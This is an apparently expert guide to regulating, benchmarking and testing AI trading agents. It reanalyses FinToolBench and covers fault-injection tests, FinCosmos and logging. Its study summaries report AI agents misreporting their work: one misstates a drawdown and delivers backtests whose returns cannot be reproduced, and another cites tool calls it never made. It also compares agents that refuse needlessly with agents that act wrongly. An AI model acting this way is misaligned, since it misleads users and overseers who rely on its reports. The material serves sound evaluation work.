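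Checking the data again matters more when an agent has several sources. Robinhood also announced paid data from 11 outside companies, so an agent might base a decision on one company's figures and trade at Robinhood's prices. Robinhood also plans to offer weekend trading in some US shares from early 2027, if regulators approve. Software that treats Friday's close as the latest price until Monday will then be wrong for those shares.

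### What US and EU law requires

In the US, the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010) requires automatic checks before an order reaches an exchange. It applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, or that give customers access to one. Their systems must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, fall outside set price or size bounds, or appear to be duplicates. The firm generally has to control these checks itself rather than leave them to a customer's agent.

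The rule doesn't bind the customer or the developer of an outside agent. It may not bind the customer's broker either, if that broker passes its orders to another firm for execution. Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents, but that doesn't change the checks the rule requires for their orders.

The EU has more detailed standards, known as RTS 6, for investment firms that use *algorithmic trading*, in which a computer decides such things as whether, when or at what price to trade, with little or no human involvement. Firms must set limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages they send to a market. They must also be able to cancel all their open orders at once. If a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must shut it off until a staff member restarts it. That check could stop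 an agent that buys the same share every minute.

An agent that trades on standing instructions seems to fit the EU definition, but a private customer who runs one is not an investment firm. A broker that hosts the agent would find it harder to argue that the standards don't apply.

Both sets of rules mainly protect markets and firms from orders that are far too large, too frequent or badly priced. They miss many errors that matter to one customer:

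| Error | Would the required checks stop it? | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| Buying 200 shares at $51.20 on the strength of a $50.00 quote | No, the order is small and at the market price | Compare with the price behind the decision |
| Buying Forward Industries instead of Ford | No, the order itself is valid | Confirm the instrument |
| Ordering 40,000 fund units instead of 400 | Probably, if the cost exceeds the customer's credit limit | Confirm the unit |
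| Selling shares because the agent read pence as pounds | No, the sale looks normal | Confirm the unit |
| Sending the same order twice | Perhaps, since the US rule requires a check for duplicates | Look up the first order |
| Trading on yesterday's approval | No, the broker may not know when the user approved | Set an expiry time |

A price limit based on an old quote can also pass the broker's check, because the broker allows some distance between the limit and the current market price. If it accepts any limit within 5% of the market price, it will accept one that is 2.4% off because the quote is old. A developer could ask the broker for tighter bounds, but the broker still wouldn't know which price the user had seen. Only the agent's software has that record, so it has to compare the price the user saw with the current one.

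## Reading a benchmark score: the three mismatch rates of FinToolBench

Someone choosing a model for an agent will probably start with published test scores, but most financial tests grade only the final answer. FinToolBench, which Lu and colleagues published in March 2026, also grades the agent's choice of tools. Its three *mismatch rates* measure how often a model used a tool with the wrong timeliness, intent or market domain.

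These rates are easy to misread without knowing how often each model called a tool. On timeliness, the small model Qwen3-8B had a mismatch rate of 33% and GPT-4o had 35%, but Qwen3-8B called a tool for 87% of the questions and GPT-4o for only 23%.

### How the test works

Lu and colleagues started with 5,470 free data tools and kept 760. Of these, 261 came from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for APIs, and the rest from AkShare. They removed RapidAPI tools that had no description, allowed too few requests, required a bank card or needed more than a simple access key. Every remaining tool had to work at least once.

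Qwen3-8B then labelled each tool by how often its data is updated, which of the three kinds of action it performs, and which asset classes or topics it covers. Each label is the majority result of three attempts.

The 295 questions come from two older collections, FinanceBench, which covers US company filings, and the Chinese OpenFinData. Qwen3-8B labeled which questions needed a tool and which tools suited them, and experts checked a sample.

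In the test, the agent receives one question and has up to five rounds of tool use, with several calls allowed in each round. Software records every call in a trace. A judge model, GPT-5.1, then reviews each call three times, once for each label, and decides whether the label fits the question. The main measures are:

- **Invocation rate:** questions with at least one tool call ÷ all questions
- **Execution rate:** questions whose last tool call returned usable output ÷ questions with at least one tool call
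- **Mismatch rate:** questions with at least one mismatched call ÷ questions with at least one tool call

(The paper also reports an execution rate over all questions.) GPT-5.1 separately scores each answer from 0 to 1.

One bad call marks the whole question as a mismatch, which penalises agents that make many calls. If each call has a 15% chance of a mismatch, independent of the others, the chance that a question with n calls counts as mismatched is

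1 − 0.85ⁿ

This gives 15% for one call, 39% for three and 56% for five. Doubao-Seed-1.6, a ByteDance model, made one call on 114 questions and several on 78, most often three. If it made exactly three calls on all 78, a 22% mismatch rate per call would produce its timeliness mismatch rate of 34%.

A strict rule makes sense for trading because one bad price can make an order wrong, but it also counts bad tool calls that the agent notices and discards.

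### The published results

| Model | Invocation | Execution | Answer score | Timeliness mismatch | Intent mismatch | Domain mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 65.1% | 50.0% | 0.40 | 34.4% | 65.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.1% | 33.9% | 0.42 | 33.1% | 68.9% | 16.7% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 44.1% | 47.7% | 0.28 | 46.2% | 72.3% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 61.8% | 0.23 | 35.3% | 50.0% | 11.8% |

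The models in the table are too old for it to be useful in choosing a model today. GPT-4o dates from 2024, Doubao-Seed-1.6 and Qwen3-8B from 2025, and GLM-4.7-Flash from January 2026.

The low execution rates are probably due as much to the free tools as to the models. In *BankerToolBench* (April 2026), a test of investment-banking work, the share of tool calls that failed ranged from 2.3% for GPT-5.4 to 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the agents recovered from most of the errors. That test used different tools and counted individual calls, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a current model with reliable tools will fail far less often than the table implies.

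### The counts behind the percentages

The paper gives percentages to two decimals, which is precise enough to recover the number of questions behind each one. For Qwen3-8B, 87.12% of 295 is 257 questions with a tool call, and 33.07% of 257 is 85 timeliness mismatches. The same method works for the other models:

| Model | Questions with a tool call | Timeliness mismatches | Mismatch rate, with 95% margin | Mismatches as a share of all questions | Tool used without a timeliness mismatch, as a share of all questions |
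|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 192 of 295 | 66 | 34% ± 7 | 22% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 257 of 295 | 85 | 33% ± 6 | 29% | 58% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 130 of 295 | 60 | 46% ± 9 | 20% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 68 of 300 | 24 | 35% ± 11 | 8% | 15% |

The margin shows how far the rate could be off by chance, given the number of questions. For a rate p over n questions, it is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For GPT-4o that is

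1.96 × √(0.353 × 0.647 ÷ 68) = 0.114, or about 11 percentage points.

GPT-4o's true timeliness mismatch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 47%. It also had the lowest domain rate, but with 8 mismatches in 68 questions, its lead over Qwen3-8B could be due to chance, which is a less likely explanation for its lower intent rate.

Even with precise rates, the comparison would be unfair because each model chose when to use a tool. GPT-4o may have called tools only for questions where the right tool was obvious. A better comparison would use only the questions on which both models called a tool.

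Lu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o prioritises safety and precision, though they add that it often fails to attempt questions that need a tool. Its timeliness mismatch rate, 8% of all questions, does look the safest. But GPT-4o used a tool without a timeliness mismatch on only 15% of the questions, and its answers scored lowest. An agent that answers from memory avoids mismatched calls but may still give the user last year's price.

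More recent evidence also suggests that low tool use is a poor sign of safety. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) compared 18 agent configurations and measured how well evidence supported their answers. Responses that used financial data scored 26.3 points higher, after adjustment for the configuration and the type of task. The gap was 8.3 points among responses for which the agent had retrieved some kind of evidence. This doesn't prove that the data caused the higher scores, and agents still misused some of what they found.

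The counts also come from one run per question, and an agent may choose different tools on another run. When *DFAH-Bench* (2026) replayed financial decision tasks, the decisions agreed 94–95% of the time but the tool paths only 67–69%, according to a summary in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026). A second run of FinToolBench could therefore give somewhat different mismatch rates even if the answers stayed the same.

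Another oddity is that GPT-4o's figures don't fit 295 questions. The paper gives GPT-4o's invocation rate as 22.67%, which is 68 of 300, while 67 of 295 would be 22.71%. (34 of 150 would also fit, but 300 is much closer to the size of the test.) Perhaps the researchers ran GPT-4o on an earlier version of the question set. Five extra questions would hardly change the rates, but the researchers may not have tested all four models on exactly the same questions.

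### Do the questions need tools?

FinToolBench is supposed to contain only questions that require a tool. One way to check this is to compare the answers that followed a successful last tool call with all the others. The paper reports the first group's average score as the "conditional score."

The appendix defines the conditional score as the answer score divided by the share of all questions whose last call succeeded. For Qwen3-8B, this gives 0.4234 ÷ 0.2949 = 1.44, which is impossible because no answer can score more than 1. The appendix formula is probably a mistake, because the results table gives 0.4040, which is possible under the main text's definition of the score as a simple average over the questions with a successful last call.

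If the main text is right, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.40 on the 87 questions whose last call succeeded. Its average on the other 208 was

(0.4234 × 295 − 0.4040 × 87) ÷ 208 = 0.43.

So Doubao-Seed-1.6's answers were no better when the last call worked. Some of the 208 may have had a useful call before the last one failed, but the model also answered every question correctly in three categories without calling any tool. GPT-4o, by contrast, averaged 0.67 after a successful last call and 0.16 otherwise. The tools may have helped it, or it may have used them on easier questions.

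Some questions seem to include their own data, such as one that asks for the risk of a Chinese money-market fund "using the downside risk data provided below". FinanceBench has also been public since 2023, so models may have learned some of its answers in training. If a question doesn't need a tool, answering it from the text isn't a mistake, and a low invocation rate is less worrying.

Qwen3-8B had an unusual advantage on invocation because FinToolBench kept only the questions that this same model had judged to need tools. Unsurprisingly, it called tools most often.

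### What an intent mismatch probably means

In FinToolBench, between 50% and 72% of tool-using questions had an intent mismatch. The paper describes intent restraint as never moving to a transaction without explicit authorisation, so a reader could easily conclude that agents did something unauthorised on most of these questions.

A more likely explanation is that many questions required an evaluation and the agents used plain data tools to answer them. For example, an agent asked whether a fund is risky might look up the fund's past losses. The judge may record a mismatch because the tool is labeled "informational" and the question requires an assessment, even though a careful analyst would also get the facts first.

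This is an inference, but several details support it:

- **The tools could hardly trade.** Placing an order usually requires access to a customer's account, and the researchers removed RapidAPI tools that needed more than a simple key. AkShare only fetches data.
- **The judge looks for a match.** Its prompt asks whether the tool's intent matches what the question requires. An informational tool can fail this test on an advisory question even though it does less than the user asked for.
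- **The rate varies with the type of question.** For Doubao-Seed-1.6, it was 84–92% on questions that asked for an interpretation of the economy, an industry or a share, and 19% on questions that asked for a calculated figure.
- **The agents followed instructions that encourage such mismatches.** Their prompt told them to prefer informational tools to advisory ones when both fit.

The researchers could settle the matter by counting the labels on the mismatched calls. If most of these calls used informational tools for evaluative questions, the intent rate provides almost no information about unauthorised action. If most used advisory tools for factual questions, the agents were offering unrequested opinions, which would matter to a firm not authorised to give advice. Anyone who relies on the intent rate should first check the tool labels in the project's code repository and whether a later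 version has changed them.

### Timeliness without a timestamp

The timeliness rate also measures something narrower than its name suggests. Many of the questions concern periods that ended long ago, such as Nike's costs from 2016 to 2018 or American Express's profit margin in 2022, so their answers don't quickly go out of date. If an agent uses a live-price tool for the Nike question, the judge can reasonably record a timeliness mismatch because the agent chose the wrong tool, even though the data may be fresh.

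The opposite error, a stale response from a tool labelled real-time, can go unnoticed because the label doesn't give the age of a particular response. The paper prints only the intent prompt, which gives the judge the question and the tool's name, label and description, but not the output or its date. If the timeliness prompt gives the judge the same information, a real-time tool that returns last week's price will pass.

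The labels may be wrong. Taking the majority of Qwen3-8B's three votes removes occasional errors, but if the provider's description calls a delayed feed "live", the model will probably be wrong all three times.

The one-bad-call rule makes the judge's errors matter more. GPT-5.1 scored each answer three times but judged each call only once per label. If it wrongly rejected 10% of good calls, it would mark 27% of questions with three good calls as mismatches (1 − 0.9³).

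### Showing the labels to the agent

Lu and colleagues also built FATR, a method for making an agent pay attention to the labels. All four models in the results table used it. Each question goes through these steps:

1. A search program finds the 20 tools whose descriptions are most similar to the question.
2. The software shows the model a card for each tool, with its name, description, arguments and three labels.
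3. The model works out what timeliness, intent and domain the question needs, then picks the tools whose labels fit best.
4. The software runs the call, records it and returns the result, after shortening it if it is very long.
5. The model makes another call or answers.

FATR can also remove unsuitable tools before the model sees them, but this is optional.

To find out whether the labels help, the researchers ran Doubao-Seed-1.6 with the same search and execution software but without labels on the cards. The percentages they report for that version fit only one number of tool-using questions, 214, which makes it possible to recover these counts too:

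| | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tool call | 214 | 192 |
| Last call succeeded | 99 (46.3%) | 96 (50.0%) |
| Timeliness mismatch | 88 (41.1%) | 66 (34.4%) |
| Intent mismatch | 142 (66.4%) | 126 (65.6%) |
| Domain mismatch | 46 (21.5%) | 33 (17.2%) |

All the rates improved, but the counts make the improvement look less certain. The execution rate rose even though the number of successes fell slightly, because the agent made fewer failed attempts. Timeliness mismatches fell by 22, and so did the number of questions with a tool call. The labels may have led the agent to better tools, or may mostly have stopped it from using tools where it would have chosen badly. The intent rate hardly changed, as one would expect if most intent mismatches came from how the judge compares labels.

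Chance could also explain the 6.7-percentage-point fall in the timeliness rate, because the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 9 points if the two runs are treated as independent. Comparing the runs question by question would give a more precise answer.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that the agent sees the same labels that the judge uses. Suppose a feed delayed by 15 minutes is labeled "real-time". The agent chooses it because of the label, and the judge approves it for the same reason. The mismatch rate improves even though the price is still 15 minutes old.

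### Three cases with and without labels

The paper's three case studies compare single runs, so the differences may be partly luck. The clearest success is the question about the Chinese money-market fund. The agent made fewer calls with the labels, but it answered correctly with and without them.

Another question asked whether American Express's operating margin was improving, and whether that was a useful measure for such a company. Without labels, the agent passed an argument the tool didn't accept, got an error and never answered. With labels, it kept going after two empty responses and concluded that the margin had not improved. The judge marked this wrong because the reference answer was that operating margin is the wrong measure for this company. The agent had found relevant data but didn't address the second half of the question.

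The Nike case is the most worrying. The agent had to calculate Nike's cost of goods sold as a share of revenue, averaged over the financial years 2016 to 2018. The correct answer was 55.1%. Without labels, the agent found the historical figures unavailable and reported that it couldn't calculate the average. With labels, it found a gross margin of 38.6%, subtracted it from 100% and answered 61.4%.

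The subtraction is valid, because gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of goods. But the correct answer implies that Nike's average margin for those years was 44.9%, not 38.6%, so the agent used mis-scoped data. Both versions score zero for the answer on the benchmark, although a user would be much better off with "I can't calculate this" than with a wrong figure and a tidy trace behind it. A test for trading agents should score a refusal like this above a wrong number.

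### What a low mismatch rate can tell a reader

An agent with a low mismatch rate and a high invocation rate is probably good at choosing suitable kinds of tool from a long list. These rates are especially useful to a developer who has rewritten some tool descriptions and wants to know whether the agent now chooses better. The developer should compare results on the same questions before and after the change, and look at the counts as well as the rates.

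A low rate doesn't mean that the agent's figures are right. Here is how the three rates would treat some of the errors from earlier sections:

| Error | Would a mismatch rate catch it? |
|---|---|
| Using a daily closing-price tool to find Ford's price now | Yes, under timeliness, if the label is right |
| Using a crypto-asset tool for a question about shares | Yes, under domain |
| Getting yesterday's price from a real-time tool | Probably not, because the label still fits |
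| Fetching the price of Forward Industries instead of Ford | Probably not, because both are shares |
| Reading pence as pounds | No, because the tool was suitable |
| Using a Shanghai share tool for a share in New York | Not from the label, which doesn't specify a country |
| Answering from memory | No, because questions without a tool call don't count |
| Selling shares without permission | In principle, under intent, but the test had few if any tools that could do it |

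An agent can also choose the right tool, get the right figure and then not use it. If a model fetches Ford's current price but reports one from memory, none of the three mismatch rates would count the error. *ToolFailBench* (2026) measured how often 17 models ignored a correct tool result, and the median rate was 12.24% for finance and 0.68% for cybersecurity. One possible reason is that models remember plausible share prices and company values from training, and these compete with what the tool returns. *ToolFailBench* cautions that the gap may also reflect the particular values used in the test.

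Other tests avoid labels. *FinMCP-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on financial tools that use the Model Context Protocol, compares the tools an agent called with a reference set. This removes the ambiguity about intent, but it can penalise an agent for using a different tool that works just as well. Comparing tool names also can't show whether a tool returned an old price. Checking that requires the correct price at the time of the call.

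## Test the agent on live and deliberately faulty data

The hardest part of checking an agent is knowing the correct figure, and a developer who plants an error in the agent's data already knows it. The test needs a small program between the agent and its data service that passes most responses through unchanged and alters one detail in each of the others. The test also needs a simulated broker, so that mistakes don't lose real money.

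### Build pairs that differ in one fault

Each test case has a clean version, on which the agent should go ahead, and a faulty version that is the same except for one fault:

| Fault | Clean version | Faulty version | Right response to the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old timestamp | A Ford quote from 5 seconds ago | The same quote, dated three hours ago | Fetch again, and don't trade if the new copy is also old |
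| No timestamp | A quote with its time | The same quote without it | Use another source, or don't trade |
| Wrong currency | A London share at 250, labelled pence | The same share at 250, labelled pounds | Compare with an earlier price or the company's market value |
| Wrong listing | Glencore's London quote | Glencore's Johannesburg quote | Request the London quote again |
| Wrong country | The UK tax rule for a UK taxpayer | The US rule for the same person | Reject the rule and look up the UK one |
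| Information only | "Buy 16 Ford shares" | "What would 16 Ford shares cost?", with the same trading tool available | Report the cost and place no order |

The Johannesburg quote should be complete, with its own price, currency and exchange code. If the developer changed only the exchange code, it would not match the price and currency, which is a different fault and probably easier to spot.

The agent's result on the faulty version is informative only if it can pass the clean version. An agent that can't buy 16 Ford shares with good data won't buy them with bad data either, so its inability to place the order would be mistaken for caution.

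A price that is three hours old is an easy case, so the developer should also test prices near the freshness limit. If the limit is 60 seconds, the tests should include prices that are 50 and 70 seconds old. In half of the stale cases, the second request should return a fresh price. In the other half, every request should return the same old price. An agent that can handle only the first kind may keep requesting a new price forever, or give up and trade on the stale one.

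In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) separately disturbed four stages of tool use: the tool's description, the user's request, the tool's output and the running software. Across 15,456 cases and seven models, faulty output did the most damage, which suggests concentrating tests there.

**A developer can test whether the agent uses the price it fetched.** *ToolFailBench* does this with 750 tasks in which a simulated tool returns a value the model is unlikely to guess. If the answer contains a different value, the model has not used the result. For example, the tool could return $14.10 for Ford when the model probably remembers something near $12. The value must still be believable, because an agent that questions a Ford price of $140 is behaving sensibly.

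The benchmark also has 250 control tasks that need no tool. Most of the 19 models called a tool on fewer than 2% of these, but Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, did so on 78%. Without the controls, the benchmark might not distinguish a model that calls tools indiscriminately from one that calls them only when needed.

### Record what the agent saw before it acted

The result of each run is more than a pass or a fail. The same response can be right on one version of a case and wrong on the other:

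| Response | On the faulty version | On the clean version |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the figure without comment | Wrong action | Correct |
| Warns the user but trades anyway | Wrong action | Needless warning |
| Fetches again, then uses a good figure | Correct | Correct, but slower |
| Asks the user | Correct if only the user can settle it | Needless question |
| Refuses | Correct if no good figure is available | Needless refusal |

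The developer should take these results from the trace and the simulated account, because the agent's reply can be misleading. One small model in *ToolFailBench*, glm-4-9b, made no valid tool calls, but some of its answers cited a tool by name and gave plausible values.

It also matters whether the agent could have known that the figure was wrong. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in the tools of shop and airline agents and recorded when evidence against each fault first became available to the agent. It included 1,191 faulty cases, and an agent faced each one only after passing the same case without the fault.

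In one type of fault, the agent asked to change a flight booking and the tool reported success but changed nothing. A broker's tool that acknowledges an order it never placed would do the same. In the main comparison, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs:

| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before relying on the report | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

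The 72% failure rate combines two groups of failures that need different fixes. In 84 runs, the agent relied on the report without checking first, which a developer can fix by having ordinary code read the booking back every time. In the other 17, the agent had the evidence and still went wrong, so more data won't help and the software has to block the next step.

Results varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Luna read the booking back first in all 29 of its runs and failed once, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never read it back and failed all 30 of its runs. Small details of the tools also affected the failure rate. When He et al. removed a cue that prompted agents to read the booking back, failures in a matched comparison rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115.

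Another fault moved the return flight to a date before the outbound one. Both dates arrived in the same response, so the agent could have detected the error without another call. Agents used the impossible date in all 149 runs. Similarly, including a timestamp with a price may not stop an agent from using stale data unless software checks the timestamp.

### Score wrong actions and needless refusals separately

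An agent that refuses every request never makes a bad trade, so the number of wrong actions alone is a poor score. Overall accuracy is poor too. Suppose two agents each take 300 pairs, a wrong action costs $80 on average, and a needless refusal costs the user $2 worth of time (all invented figures):

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions on 300 faulty versions | 24 (8%) | 6 (2%) |
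| Needless refusals on 300 clean versions | 6 (2%) | 24 (8%) |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Cost of 10,000 real requests, 1% of them faulty | $1,036 | $1,744 |
| Cost of 10,000 real requests, 10% of them faulty | $6,760 | $3,040 |

If 1% of requests are faulty, agent A makes 8 wrong trades (100 × 8%), which cost $640, and refuses 198 good requests (9,900 × 2%), which costs $396. Agent B costs more because it refuses so many good requests, but it becomes cheaper than agent A once more than about 2.4% of requests are faulty. The developer has to estimate the share of faulty requests from the real feed, because a test in which half the cases are deliberately faulty doesn't measure it.

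These averages also hide the worst errors. A stale quote might cost $49 on a $10,000 order, while the confusion of pence and pounds described earlier led to an order for £100,000 of a fund instead of £1,000. One order like that can outweigh many ordinary mistakes. The developer should calculate the cost of each wrong action by comparing the simulated account with what it would have held after the right response, and report the largest loss alongside the total. A refusal can also be expensive, for example when the agent fails to carry out a sale the user ordered to limit losses.

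### How many trials are enough

If the agent's true failure rate is p and the test cases are independent, the chance that it handles 300 faulty cases without a wrong action is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. Such a result would therefore be unlikely if the failure rate were above 1%, but it doesn't show that the rate is far below 1%.

The same calculation works for any number of trials n. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

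p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the highest failure rate that a clean record still allows, at 95% confidence. For an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day:

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Wrong actions a day at that rate, if every action met a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 200 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
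| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 |

The last column is a worst case because it applies the failure rate for faulty cases to every request, and most real requests involve no fault. If one request in 100 involves a fault, the agent with 300 clean trials would take at most about 0.2 wrong actions a day because of these faults, or one every five days. That may be tolerable for one person with a small account, but a company that runs the agent for 100,000 such customers could see up to about 20,000 wrong actions a day.

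Three things make the true limit worse than 3/n suggests:

- **Several kinds of fault.** Three hundred trials spread evenly over six faults are only 50 of each, so the failure rate on wrong currencies, say, could still be 6%.
- **Repeated cases.** Thirty runs of each of ten cases are not 300 independent trials, because an agent that handles a case once will probably handle it again. They aren't merely ten trials either. When He and colleagues repeated runs with the same agent and case, the timing of the evidence changed category in 11 of 89 groups.
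- **Faults nobody thought of.** The rule covers only faults like those in the test.

One failure in 300 cases raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. If a developer then fixes the problem and reruns the same cases, a clean result can't be taken at face value, because the fix was made for those cases. The developer should keep some pairs unused for a final test.

### Test long tasks and live data

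An agent that passes tests on single requests can still fail when a task takes many steps. If each of seven tool calls independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all seven are right is 0.95⁷, or about 70%.

*FinMCP-Bench* measured how well six models, all from 2025 or earlier, chose tools on tasks of different lengths. Its 613 cases draw on the logs of a Chinese fund-investment app and use 65 of the app's tools. The best models called exactly the reference tools in the reference order on 65.5% of single-tool questions, 10.6% of multi-tool questions and 4.1% of multi-turn conversations. This standard is very strict. The model that scored 10.6% on multi-tool questions still called 72% of the reference tools.

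Developers should plant faults at different points in a task. A stale price in the second of seven calls may pass through three calculations before it reaches an order, and by then the agent's context may contain no sign that the price was old.

As well as planting faults, testers should run the agent on live data, where it reads real feeds and trades through the simulated broker. Recomputing the correct answer each time the agent replies, as LiveSearch does for its questions, catches faults that nobody thought to plant. Comparing the reply with the data as of the last refresh, as ChurnBench does, then separates stale answers from misunderstood questions. The simulated broker must fill purchases at the ask, reject some orders and partly fill others, or the test will miss errors in how the agent handles orders.

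A live test may run for a month without a share split or a trading halt in any share the agent holds. The developer should save every response from the feed, so that a halt that occurs once can become a permanent test case. The tests should also cover the few weeks a year when London is four hours ahead of New York instead of five, because an agent that assumes a fixed time difference will misjudge the age of a price by an hour.

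### Why a satisfied user is weak evidence

Many developers evaluate an agent by whether users approve its work or by having a judge model read the results. FinCosmos, a test that Cao and colleagues published in November 2026, compared both methods with checks by ordinary programs.

In each session, a language model plays an investor with a particular trading strategy in mind. The investor starts with a vague request and reveals details only when the agent raises them. The agent must find its own data on the web, then write a *backtest*, a calculation of how the strategy would have performed in the past. The agent may not use data from after a cutoff date. Programs then check the delivered files and recalculate the results, and any of 15 critical failures disqualifies the session.

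The researchers tested four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Kimi Code) and a model without tools. Each attempted ten tasks three times, for 150 sessions. The investor signed off on 35 of them, or 23%. None passed the programs' checks. Of the 120 sessions by the four agents, this many got through each step and all the steps before it:

| Step | Sessions left |
|---|---|
| The agent delivered the strategy the investor wanted | 25 |
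| It used no data from after the cutoff | 15 |
| Its simulated trades came after the signals for them, with no use of future data | 14 |
| The trades it delivered reproduced the returns it reported | 0 |

In one approved session, the investor asked for shares that had recently done badly and might recover, but Kimi Code delivered a strategy that ranked shares by how well they had recently done. It also reported a worst fall of 18.96%, when its own data showed 21.91%, beyond the 20% at which the investor wanted to stop.

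A judge model was stricter than the investor but still let through 17 of the 35 approved sessions:

| Sessions out of 30 | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the investor | 9 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Also passed by the judge model | 7 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Also passed by the programs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the investor's approval, Gemini CLI tied for first place. By the judge's verdict, it came last.

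On the four critical questions it decided, the judge agreed with human experts almost as closely as they agreed with each other. But it worked from the conversation and the report, and many of the errors showed up only when a program recalculated the returns from the trades. User approval has the same weakness. It is good evidence that the user wants the trade but poor evidence that the data are right, because the approval screen may show a share, a quantity and a price without any sign that the price is an hour old.

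The figure of zero somewhat understates the agents' performance. Two strict completeness checks failed nearly every session, and without them two sessions would have passed. In 29 of the 35 approved sessions, the agent left out its trades or prices, so its returns were impossible to check but not necessarily false. In the five approved sessions where a program could rebuild the returns, none matched what the agent reported. The agents also had only five minutes per turn and ran out of time in 70% of turns, so they would probably do better with more time. The investor's approval is still an unreliable test, because 15 of the approved sessions contained the wrong strategy and 15 used future data in some way.

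The tasks were possible, since an agent with memory that lasted between sessions passed all ten. It took a median of 34.5 attempts per task, with feedback from the checks. This is encouraging for developers who give their agents detailed feedback, but it also shows why an agent that has practised on one test should be evaluated on a different one.

### Test the limits with the model switched off

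Some of the most important protections shouldn't depend on the model, and the developer can test them by disabling it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that such protections were mostly missing. It rated each design on whether it could anticipate a crash, react quickly, contain losses and recover. The designs received no credit on 39 of the 60 ratings and full credit on none. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model.

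Seven of the designs had published code, but none of it enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. Four releases lacked a component that their paper or documentation described. In one, the missing component was the agent meant to manage risk. Developers who adopt a published design should therefore test its code rather than rely on its diagram.

The ratings apply to papers, and a running system may have protections that its paper leaves out. None of the seven releases could send orders to a broker, so anyone who trades with one must have written that part themselves and may have added limits. Still, people who copy a popular design are likely to copy its gaps. Wang and Saxena note that the most widely used design, TradingAgents, has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

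TradingAgents took over four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration. By the earlier formula, a share with 40% annual volatility typically moves about 0.26% in that time, or $26 on a $10,000 order. A price that was current when the agent started would be outside a 0.1% tolerance by the time it finished.

Three tests follow from these findings:

- **Stop the model from responding** while the simulated price falls past the user's loss limit. The software should still cancel open purchases and carry out any sale the user authorised in advance.
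- **Send an oversized order straight to the order program.** It should reject the order whatever explanation comes with it.
- **Measure the time from the first price request to the order**, and compare it with the freshness limit.

Tests of a single agent can't show what happens when many act alike. In the review's simulated market, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%, with no attacker involved. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model removed the effect.

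### What to record after release

Testing continues after release because feeds, models and rules all change. Some of it needs no human reviewer. For every order, software can compare the price the agent used in its decision with the price the user paid. If the average gap starts to grow, a feed may have slowed down. The developer can also test the agent on a few planted faults in a simulated account every day, and on the full set whenever the model or a tool changes.

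When something does go wrong, the trace has to hold enough to reconstruct the decision:

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The user's exact words, and each draft they approved, with times | Did the user authorise this? |
| The model's version, its instructions and the tools it could use | Would the agent do the same today? |
| Every tool call, with its arguments, full response and errors | Was the figure wrong, or did the agent misread it? |
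| The observation, publication and fetch times of each price, with its source, exchange and currency | Was the figure stale or about something else? |
| Defaults, tax rules and freshness limits applied, with their dates | Did the software use the right rule? |
| The result of each check before the order | Did a check fail, or did nobody run it? |
| The order's identifier, the broker's replies, and the holdings before and after | What happened in the account? |

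If a customer complains that the agent paid $12.50 for Ford after quoting $12.00, a trace that holds only the $12.00 figure can't show whether the price was old, belonged to another stock or came from the model's memory. The developer can tell within minutes if the trace also holds the full response and its timestamps.

A separate program should write the trace as events happen, so that a crash in the agent's session, like the one that preceded Lobstar Wilde's transfer, doesn't erase it. The model's own explanation is worth keeping, but it is weaker evidence than the data and the order. In ReguSim, a model broke the price limit in the same response in which it cited that limit. Full traces also contain account details, so the developer needs to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

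US brokers have a further reason to keep such records. In December 2025, FINRA added AI agents to its annual oversight report, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The relevant section, FINRA's *GenAI*, warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's results hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, tracking which model version they used and when, and having people review results. For agents, it suggests they also consider monitoring access to systems and data, tracking actions and decisions, and deciding where a human should step in.

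FINRA presents these as suggestions, although its existing rules on supervision and record-keeping still bind brokers. The section mentions that inaccurate market data can affect decisions, but it sets no standard for how old a price may be. A broker could therefore follow every suggestion and keep complete records while still trading on stale prices.

According to Almazora, FINRA's 2027 report goes further, suggesting safeguards that include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. Taken literally, the last safeguard would rule out an agent that buys shares. FINRA may be referring to agents that firms use for internal work, since it had earlier listed trade execution agents among the types that firms were beginning to explore. A broker that lets an agent trade can come close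 to the suggested limit on access by giving the trading credential only to the order program. It should also test the shutdown by having the person with that authority stop the agent while an order is open, then checking that nothing more goes through.
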